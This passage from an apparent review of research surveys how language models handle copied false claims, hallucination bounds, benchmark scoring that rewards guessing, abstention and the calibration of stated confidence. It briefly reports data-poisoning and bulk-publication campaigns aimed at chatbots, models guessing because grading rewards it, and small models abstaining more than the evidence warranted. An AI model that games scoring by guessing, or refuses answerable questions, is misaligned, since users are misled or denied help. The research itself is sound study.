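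These newer results show that strong models can use information about where reports came from, but not that they can find it out themselves. In a follow-up test, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol still took it into account, but they no longer had the information to calculate the exact answer. Opus matched it in only 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. Most web pages include even less information about where a report came from, since a reworded agency story may not mention the agency.

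### Claims produced in bulk

Anyone who publishes a claim on many websites can make it look widely confirmed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has audited how chatbots handle claims from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. An academic reply to those audits argues that chatbots repeat such claims mainly because searches on obscure subjects find no reliable coverage.

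The controlled experiments make both explanations plausible but don't show which matters more for chatbots in use. Copies strongly influenced the small models that Metales and colleagues tested. But Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims when given a single report and nothing that contradicted it, so a shortage of other coverage would be enough to mislead it. In GroupQA, an opposing passage made models harder to persuade. Where missing coverage is the main problem, publishing one accurate article may help more than removing dozens of copies.

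False claims can also enter the training text. Metales and colleagues cite poisoning experiments in which changes to models' answers rose sharply with the share of false claims. Such a claim could then influence an answer twice, once through training and again when a search finds it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that an outside answer influences a model more if the model already gives that answer a high probability. A wrong search result therefore has more influence when it repeats a mistake the model was already likely to make.

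Counting sources automatically is a poor defence against repeated false claims. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies, while half of the true claims came from a single source. A rule that required three reports accepted every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring two separate sources still accepted 57% of the false claims. The program for detecting copies recognised each lightly edited copy 92% of the time, and a single missed copy counted as a second source. The chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. With twenty copies it would be 81%, so publishing more copies of a false claim makes the rule more likely to accept it.

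Grouping the copies and showing a model only the earliest report from each group worked better. Across four models, this cut the share of false claims accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points. The benefit depended on recognising the copies, but the program that grouped them looked only for similar wording, so it failed to link any of 200 articles to versions that language models had reworded.

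Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which checks how many of the names, dates and figures in a later report are missing from an earlier one. Reworded copies usually add few new details, whereas a reporter who covers the event separately tends to include other witnesses and figures. The test caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the model also invented details for its rewrites, the test caught 74%.

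They then tried both tests together on 15,084 real articles to which they had added claims. Without filtering, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. Given only one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details.

Ordinary journalism was harder to sort. When people wrote two articles from the same agency story or press release, the second test recognised the connection only 17% of the time, because journalists usually add their own material. Neither test can detect when two outlets agree on a falsehood and write it up separately, since neither article copies the other.

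## What do models do when the record is thin or divided?

Checking whether texts copied each other is only useful when several texts make the same claim. On many subjects there is only one text, or there are many that disagree. The table shows three questions for which a model might give each of two answers a probability of 50%. (The hall and the fire are invented.)

| Question | What the training text contains | A good reply |
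|---|---|---|
| Did the builders of a certain village hall use brick or stone? | One mention, which left no trace in the network. Half of similar halls are brick. | "I don't know" |
| Did a town's great fire start in the bakery or the mill? | Fifty texts for each | "Accounts differ" |
| What was the first name of one of the Wright brothers? | Many texts about Orville and Wilbur | Either name |

The even split over the fire comes from frequency matching and the split over the hall comes from what other halls are like, but the probabilities don't show this difference. Entropy, a common measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is −Σ p log p, or 0.69 for all three questions. Any other formula that uses only the two probabilities would also give three identical results.

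### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for a thinly recorded fact, the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai. They asked three times and told the model to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had shown in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining can produce them even if every training text is true.

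Suppose each training document gives one person's birthday. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source would give a birthday that none of the training documents contains. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once, the singletons, by the number of documents. This works because if you remove one document at random, the others lack its fact exactly when that fact was a singleton. The chance that the removed document's fact would be new to the others is therefore the number of singletons divided by the number of documents.

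With 100 million documents and 20 million singletons, the estimate is 20%, which is a share of documents rather than people. If the other 80 million documents covered 8 million people, with ten documents each, singletons would make up 71% of the people.

A model that generates birthdays as often as they occur in real text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never encountered. For each person one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the training text gives no clue which is right, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

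error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For the birthdays, s is 0.20 and m is 364. With 100 million examples, the bound is 18.0% minus δ. With a million it is only 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing. They also prove that some perfectly calibrated method does almost as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the largest case.

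The birthday bound follows from a more general result, that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The result uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. When there are many possible falsehoods, a calibrated model's error rate in generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test. The model can only guess at birthdays it has never encountered, so it gets about half the test wrong and nearly all the birthdays it generates are false.

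Because the bound subtracts δ, it allows a miscalibrated model to make few errors. A model that always says "I don't know" makes none, but it is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text in which people state birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. The bound applies to models straight after pretraining.

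The proof also covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and Vempala point out that their argument gives no reason for a model to get sums wrong, or to invent references to articles that many documents cite. Models have made both kinds of mistake, so rarity can't be the only cause.

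### Testing the singleton argument

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons (facts that appeared only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This rate stayed below the singleton share because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share.

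Researchers repeated some training examples to make language models overconfident about the facts in them. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, 27.65% of which appeared only once in the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, though it would have kept improving under normal training.

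This reduction didn't carry over to GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Late repetition increased its hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts more often when it writes freely. It could then make fewer false statements by avoiding rare subjects, which wouldn't help a user who asks about one. Repetition was also safe here only because every training text was true. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so the theorem's authors had a part in assessing its first test.)

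A refinement from 2026 does without calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training text. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements missing from the training text. If K/|U| is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, a model that produces new statements 20% of the time produces false ones at least 19.8% of the time. This bound doesn't weaken as the training text grows, unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's earlier versions.

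Das and Srivastava assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out reasoning, since a model that had learned to add could get a new sum right. Their main experiment is also weak evidence about factual errors. They trained simple word-sequence models on customer reviews, then asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review. New texts often failed this test, but a fluent review with a false claim would have passed.

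### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, for a score of 60. Another gives the same 60 correct answers and guesses on the other 40, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. On average, the second model scores 64 and ranks higher, even though it gives 36 false answers.

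Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With t = 0.75, the model that guesses would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the other would still score 60.

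The three questions at the start of this section call for different decisions under this rule. "Brick" has a 50% chance of being right, so at t = 0.75 its expected score is −1 and the model should abstain. "Orville" also has a 50% share of the answer distribution, but it is certain to be right, so it scores a full point. A model that applied the threshold to its answer distribution would wrongly abstain here. For the fire, the score depends on whether the grader accepts only one account.

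The argument about grading identifies an incentive to guess, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from it. Stating the rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

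In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that result and tests 12 versions of four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Some prompts stated only the threshold rule, while others also told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
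|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The added line had a large effect, but once the prompt stated a threshold, its value had almost none. The models were already abstaining on 93% of questions, so they had little room to abstain more. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also had little effect on four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions, increasing their abstentions by at most 3.4 percentage points.

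The smaller models were also more cautious than they needed to be. With the added line and a threshold of 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions. Moon then used a separate program to decide which answers to release. The program relied on each model's assessment of its own answer and was adjusted using questions with known answers. It released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When adjusted on one set of questions and tested on another, it scored worse than the simple "I abstain" instruction did at a threshold of 0.75.

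Developers can also reward models for declining to answer during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

Studies of models' internal calculations suggest that models also guess about rare facts because a familiar name can suppress their tendency to decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found patterns inside Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened the pattern for unfamiliar names, the models refused questions about things they had facts about. When they strengthened the pattern for familiar names, the models invented facts about unfamiliar names.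 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless a familiar name suppresses that tendency.

A model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. If thousands of texts mention a scientist but only one gives her birthday, recognizing her name may keep the model from refusing to answer, even though it hasn't reliably learned the date. It then produces a plausible date in the same tone it would use for Einstein's. It might have answered "I don't know" for a completely unknown name, so partial knowledge of a person can make a confident error more likely.

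In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's scores for possible first tokens. They took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model answered when the difference was positive and abstained when it was negative.

Researchers tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the margin in favour of answering was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen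 model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues then adjusted the strength of individual parts of each network to find which ones affected the decision to answer or abstain. In the typical model, about 5% of the parts examined did. Parts in earlier layers tended to push the model towards answering. Parts in later layers tended to push it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on the outputs of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, so the networks contained useful information that they didn't fully use. But many of the questions concerned gaps in a supplied text, so researchers still need to test whether the same parts control answers about rare facts.

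### Ignorance and disagreement

A widely used way to detect guessing is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method samples several replies to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c), over every meaning c

where P(c) is the share of the probability that goes to meaning c. DeepSeek's three different birthdays give an entropy of 1.10, whereas three wordings of a single date would give 0.

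Semantic entropy still can't distinguish ignorance from disagreement, because it uses only the distribution over meanings. It is 0.69 for the village hall, the fire and the Wright brothers alike. It is also 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time.

A few replies may also miss some of the meanings a model could produce. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example in which the observed meanings have 79% of the probability and 21 unobserved ones have 1% each. Ten replies would include any particular one of these only about 10% of the time. The Good–Turing method can also be used here. If three of the ten replies each have a meaning that no other reply shares, it estimates that unobserved meanings have about 30% of the probability. That estimate is rough with so few replies, and the paper proposes a correction that also uses the probabilities of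 the observed meanings.

Telling ignorance from disagreement requires more information, such as how the answer changes with new evidence. One reliable document that says "brick" could settle the question about the village hall. For the fire, ten more texts that name the bakery would raise its share only from 50% to about 55% (60 of 110). More texts about Orville wouldn't make "Wilbur" a wrong answer. But this test is hard to run by adding documents to a prompt, because a large change in the answer might reflect repetition bias instead of earlier ignorance.

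### Checking an answer against its documents

When the documents behind an answer are available, software can look for disagreement directly. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide a reply into separate claims and compare each claim with every document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of two scores is the share of claims in conflict. The second takes the documents that either support or contradict a claim, calculates the share that contradict it, and averages that share over all claims. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the share for that claim is 0.25.

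Lower scores are better on both measures. Older methods often count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so a reply can get a perfect score while ignoring every document that contradicts it. ConflictScore also counts a document as supporting a claim if the document supports only part of the claim. For example, general vaccination advice and documents about allergy exceptions can both count as support for the claim that most people should be vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies.

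Liu and colleagues tested the detection step on 2,293 examples, 1,280 of which contained conflicts. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the step found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the cases it flagged were labeled as conflicts. The researchers checked 50 of the errors by hand and attributed 28 to faulty or outdated labels.

These results show that software can detect that documents disagree, but not that it can explain why, because the test required only a label of conflict or no conflict. The right response depends on the reason. Among the test's examples, false dates for the founding of the University of Warsaw call for a correction, population figures for one town from different years call for a clarification, and differing opinions on whether endless scrolling is good web design call for presenting more than one view.

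Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested questions and asked for short reports. The table shows the average percentage of claims in conflict.

| Model | No advice on conflicts | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

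Advice made little difference, and the detailed rules gave Qwen3 a worse score than no advice. But the method may penalise some balanced reports. A report that attributes opposite views to two sources can yield two one-sided claims, both of which count as conflicts. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the advice.

Telling a model about specific conflicts was more useful than giving it general instructions to consider the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with ten search results. The general instructions raised this to 86.8%, and a second attempt after feedback from ConflictScore raised it to 89.0%. Where ConflictScore had found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 74% of the wrong answers and made about 3% of the right ones wrong. GPT-4.1 mini improved by only about one point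 overall.

The feedback can also lead a model to adopt a majority view that is wrong. In Singapore, importing and selling chewing gum is illegal, but chewing it is legal. One model answered correctly that chewing gum is legal there, then changed its answer because several official-looking documents contradicted it. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so ten copies of a false report count as ten documents. It also examines only the documents supplied with the question, so it can't show whether a model's training text was thin or divided.

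### Hedging as a learned habit

Developers can teach a model to hedge on particular topics. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Presenting both sides can be sensible, since disagreement about the ethics of abortion, for example, often comes from different values, which evidence can't settle. But a model taught to do this may present both sides even when its answer distribution strongly favours one.

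Training can also make a model's caution depend on superficial features of a prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, to abstain when its estimated chance of being right fell below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of the test questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, it answered 93–94%. The added sentence contained no information about the subject, so the change can't have come from better evidence.

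The model also chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult, not which ones it could answer itself. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5, though Moon ran that test only once.

One way to tell whether a model hedges out of habit or in response to evidence is to ask it different questions about the same topic. For example, a researcher could ask for the year of a well-known court ruling on abortion, which is easy to look up, and then whether abortion is moral, which is disputed. A model that hedged equally on both would be reacting to the topic. If it hedged only on the moral question, that still wouldn't prove it had measured its uncertainty, because developers could have taught it to make that distinction.

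## What does a model's stated confidence track?

When a model writes "I am 95% sure", the number could reflect evidence, in which case it would tend to be higher when the answer is right. It could also reflect familiarity, so that an answer gets a high number because the model produces it readily or because it just appeared in the prompt. Or it could be a habit of speech that varies little between questions. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on this, and that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different one with 95%.

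### Before and after post-training

The early evidence came from token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter, so its probability can't be split between different wordings. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) described the same pattern in the pretrained model, but worse calibration after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues later got similar results with other models.

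The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that post-trained models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. But *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which post-training made overconfidence worse.

Researchers usually report expected calibration error and AUROC. To compute expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Of the three imaginary models in the first section, B would have an error of 0.18 and the other two an error of 0, including C, which gave every answer the same score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for uninformative scores,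 such as C's, and 1 when every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

The Gemma figures below come from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025).

| Model and questions | Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
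| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | Stated, as a phrase | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | Stated, as a number | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | Token probability of the answer | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard factual questions | Stated, as a number | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard factual questions | Token probability of the answer | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The hard questions came from a set designed to challenge leading models, and that selection alone makes those models look overconfident. But on the same questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, so the stated numbers left out information the models had. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 calculated almost exact probabilities from evidence in a prompt,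 but judging the reliability of its own recall is a different task.

### The same evidence in three forms

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on logic stories that contain all the relevant evidence. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, so nobody can tell whether it is in the blue one. A matching story also rules out the red box, so the pencil must be in the blue one.

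When the evidence settled the question, the model consistently expressed certainty. When it didn't, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it replied in a sentence, 27% if it could say "I don't know", and 80% if it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain. Since the evidence was the same, the difference must come from the form of the reply. The rating instructions may be partly responsible, because the model could give a 5 if it was sure the question had no definite answer.

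The researchers then looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany uncertainty. When they strengthened 20 of these patterns threefold, 32 of 34 falsely certain sentences became uncertain and 30 of 82 unjustified answers became "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 ratings changed. Suppressing the same patterns removed all expressions of uncertainty from correctly uncertain sentences. Suppressing patterns linked to certainty had no effect on certain sentences.

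Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B is certain by default and that a few patterns override this. Researchers at Anthropic found a different default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to answer unless a familiar name suppressed that response. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so it isn't clear which explains the difference. For Qwen3-4B, at least, a confidence rating of 5 may mean only that nothing in the prompt lowered the model's confidence.

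### Tracing confidence to training examples

If stated confidence is a habit of speech, it should depend more on training texts about confidence than on texts about the subject of the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, mainly on OLMo models, whose training data is public. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was right. A search program found the ten training examples that best matched the words of the question and answer, and the ten that best matched the words of the request for a probability and the model's reply to that request.

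To estimate an example's influence, the researchers compared its gradient with the gradient of the test exchange, including the stated probability. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example should also have made the exchange more likely. Each question allows 100 comparisons between a subject example and a confidence example, and the overall score is

comparisons in which the subject example had more influence / comparisons in which the confidence example had more

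A score above 1 means that texts about the subject had more influence. The table covers 4,817 questions from five sets.

| Model | Pretraining examples | Post-training examples | Both | Comparisons won by subject examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The largest model was thus the only one in which texts about confidence had more influence. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of language, but one model of that size is weak evidence. Other summaries of the same data give different results. For more than half of the questions, the most influential example for OLMo 7B was a pretraining text about confidence. For OLMo2 13B, the subject examples had more influence on average.

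The score also hardly changed when the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation, falling from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2 13B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the score mostly reflects the question, the answer and the wording of the request, and is little help in explaining why the model wrote 0.95 instead of 0.6. The search could miss relevant texts that used different words, and nobody retrained a model without the influential examples to see whether its confidence changed.

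### Components that raise confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence inside two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion weights. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and checked how the model's preference for high ratings changed. They concentrated on cases where this preference dropped sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

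They compared the two versions of each prompt and traced the difference to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen these were mostly feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama they also included attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. The components were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

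The researchers then tried to correct the ratings. For ten components, they calculated the average difference in activity between prompts containing the model's mistake and those containing the correct answer, then subtracted a fraction of this difference whenever the model rated an answer. The table shows the calibration error before the change and with the fraction that worked best.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | Llama 3.2 before | Llama 3.2 after |
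|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, short factual questions | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| NQOpen, search queries | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

Lowering every rating would also reduce overconfidence, so these gains don't show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes. The paper doesn't report AUROC, but it reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). For Llama on PopQA, the score fell from 0.495 to 0.161, a drop of 0.334. If the model was overconfident by 0.57 on average, subtracting 0.57 from every rating would lower the score by 0.57², or 0.325. A uniform reduction could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement.

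Platt scaling, a simpler method, had lower calibration error than the intervention in all four comparisons, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen. It fits a formula to a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, then uses that formula to convert a model's ratings into probabilities. The intervention is more useful as evidence about what causes the ratings, because changing ten components was enough to change them substantially.

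When asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, Qwen answered "architect". To test what these components respond to, the researchers replaced such answers with the correct one ("politician"), another wording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, all four replacements lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it is true.

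However, this test started from cases in which the truth had made the model less confident. A separate search of cases in which the truth had made the model more confident found ten leading components, none of them among the first ten. The study therefore shows that a model can have a confidence mechanism that is largely insensitive to truth, but it does not show how much of the model's stated confidence comes from that mechanism.

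### An assessment made before anyone asks

The information Gemma 3 27B uses to rate its confidence is present immediately after its answer, before it has processed a request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues took the model's internal state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same point after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Blocking the model from attending to the question and answer while it produced the rating had no greater effect than a control test.

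This assessment contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state after the answer explained 38%. The researchers interpret the additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The internal state has an advantage here because it consists of thousands of numbers instead of six.

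The additional information in stated confidence also didn't make it more accurate. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The information could include how familiar the subject is or how hard similar questions usually are, but the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) attributes overconfidence to a model's failure to take its own answer into account. This is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour, because its previously high ratings fell to the lowest level when Kumaran and colleagues hid the content of the answer. Perhaps ratings depend on whether the prompt contains an answer that is plausible to the model, but too little on which answer it is.

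### Rating alternatives the model has invented

A model may also become more confident in a claim just because the claim is in the prompt, a tendency Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. In their example, a model doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. Asked separately about 1980 and 1990, it might give each year a 90% probability, even though they can't both be right.

Their remedy has the model invent alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate prompt. (If it saw them all together, it could make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the problem.) The adjusted confidence is

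c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ w_i c_i)

where c₀ is the confidence in the original answer, c_i is the confidence in alternative i, and w_i is a weight that reduces the influence of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. An answer rated 0.9 alongside alternatives rated 0.8 and 0.7 would end up with 0.9/2.4, or about 0.38. The full method averages this with sample agreement.

To test the idea, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The model's total confidence across the ten answers was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly. If confidence tracked evidence, the total should have been lower for those questions. The next table shows calibration errors, with AUROC in brackets.

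| Model | Answer rated alone | Adjusted for alternatives | Also averaged with sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trivia | 0.240 (0.817) | 0.171 (0.853) | 0.097 (0.879) |
| GPT-4.1, hard questions | 0.547 (0.644) | 0.164 (0.729) | 0.089 (0.786) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard questions | 0.409 (0.617) | 0.105 (0.662) | 0.088 (0.762) |

In this table, the adjustment improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Confidence here is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, not a number the model wrote. With written numbers instead, the full method gave GPT-4.1 a calibration error of 0.161, compared with 0.338 for asking for several guesses and their probabilities in one reply. AUROC, which measures the separation, was slightly lower, at 0.605 against 0.632. For Gemini, both measures improved.

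The adjustment can detect when a model would give high confidence to almost any answer, but it can't correct high confidence in one widely repeated mistake. If a model rates a false answer at 0.95 and every alternative near zero, the ratings add up to about 1 and the false answer stays at about 0.95.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The strongest evidence that a model's confidence can track its accuracy comes from a training experiment. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option. At first the predictions were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics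 the models hadn't trained on. The correlation rose for every model and every set of questions.

The researchers also measured confidence differently after training. Before, the models wrote a number; afterwards, the researchers read the prediction from the network's internal state, using a probe trained along with it. Part of the rise may therefore come from the probe. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes could separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The rise also doesn't show that the models learned to state their confidence accurately, since the trained versions could only make predictions and no longer answer questions.

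Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions were based on. Besides accuracy, they measured how concentrated each answer distribution was:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the distribution and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its concentration is 0.88 but its accuracy is only 0.01.

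On medical questions, the predictions of one Qwen model had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy for many questions that it consistently got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked their accuracy on other arithmetic questions. On science and medicine, their predictions more closely followed concentration, which is how strongly a model favours one answer. Models trained on science or medicine followed concentration on every set. The researchers conclude that a model can learn how well it does on a familiar kind of question, but relies on concentration for other kinds.

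Concentration is a useful signal when a model's firm answers are usually right, but it misleads when the model has firmly learned a false answer. Giving confident replies more weight in a vote would then strengthen the mistake. Training on a model's own sample agreement has the same limitation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried such training on Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered test failed and a version changed afterwards worked, so that result still needs independent confirmation.

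### Familiarity and the training record

None of these experiments varied how often a claim appeared in the training text and then measured stated confidence in it. Xia and colleagues examined the training data most directly, but they compared the influence of a few examples per question and did not count how many texts supported each answer. The other studies used models that were already trained, so they don't show whether a claim that seems familiar to the model is one that many people wrote down.

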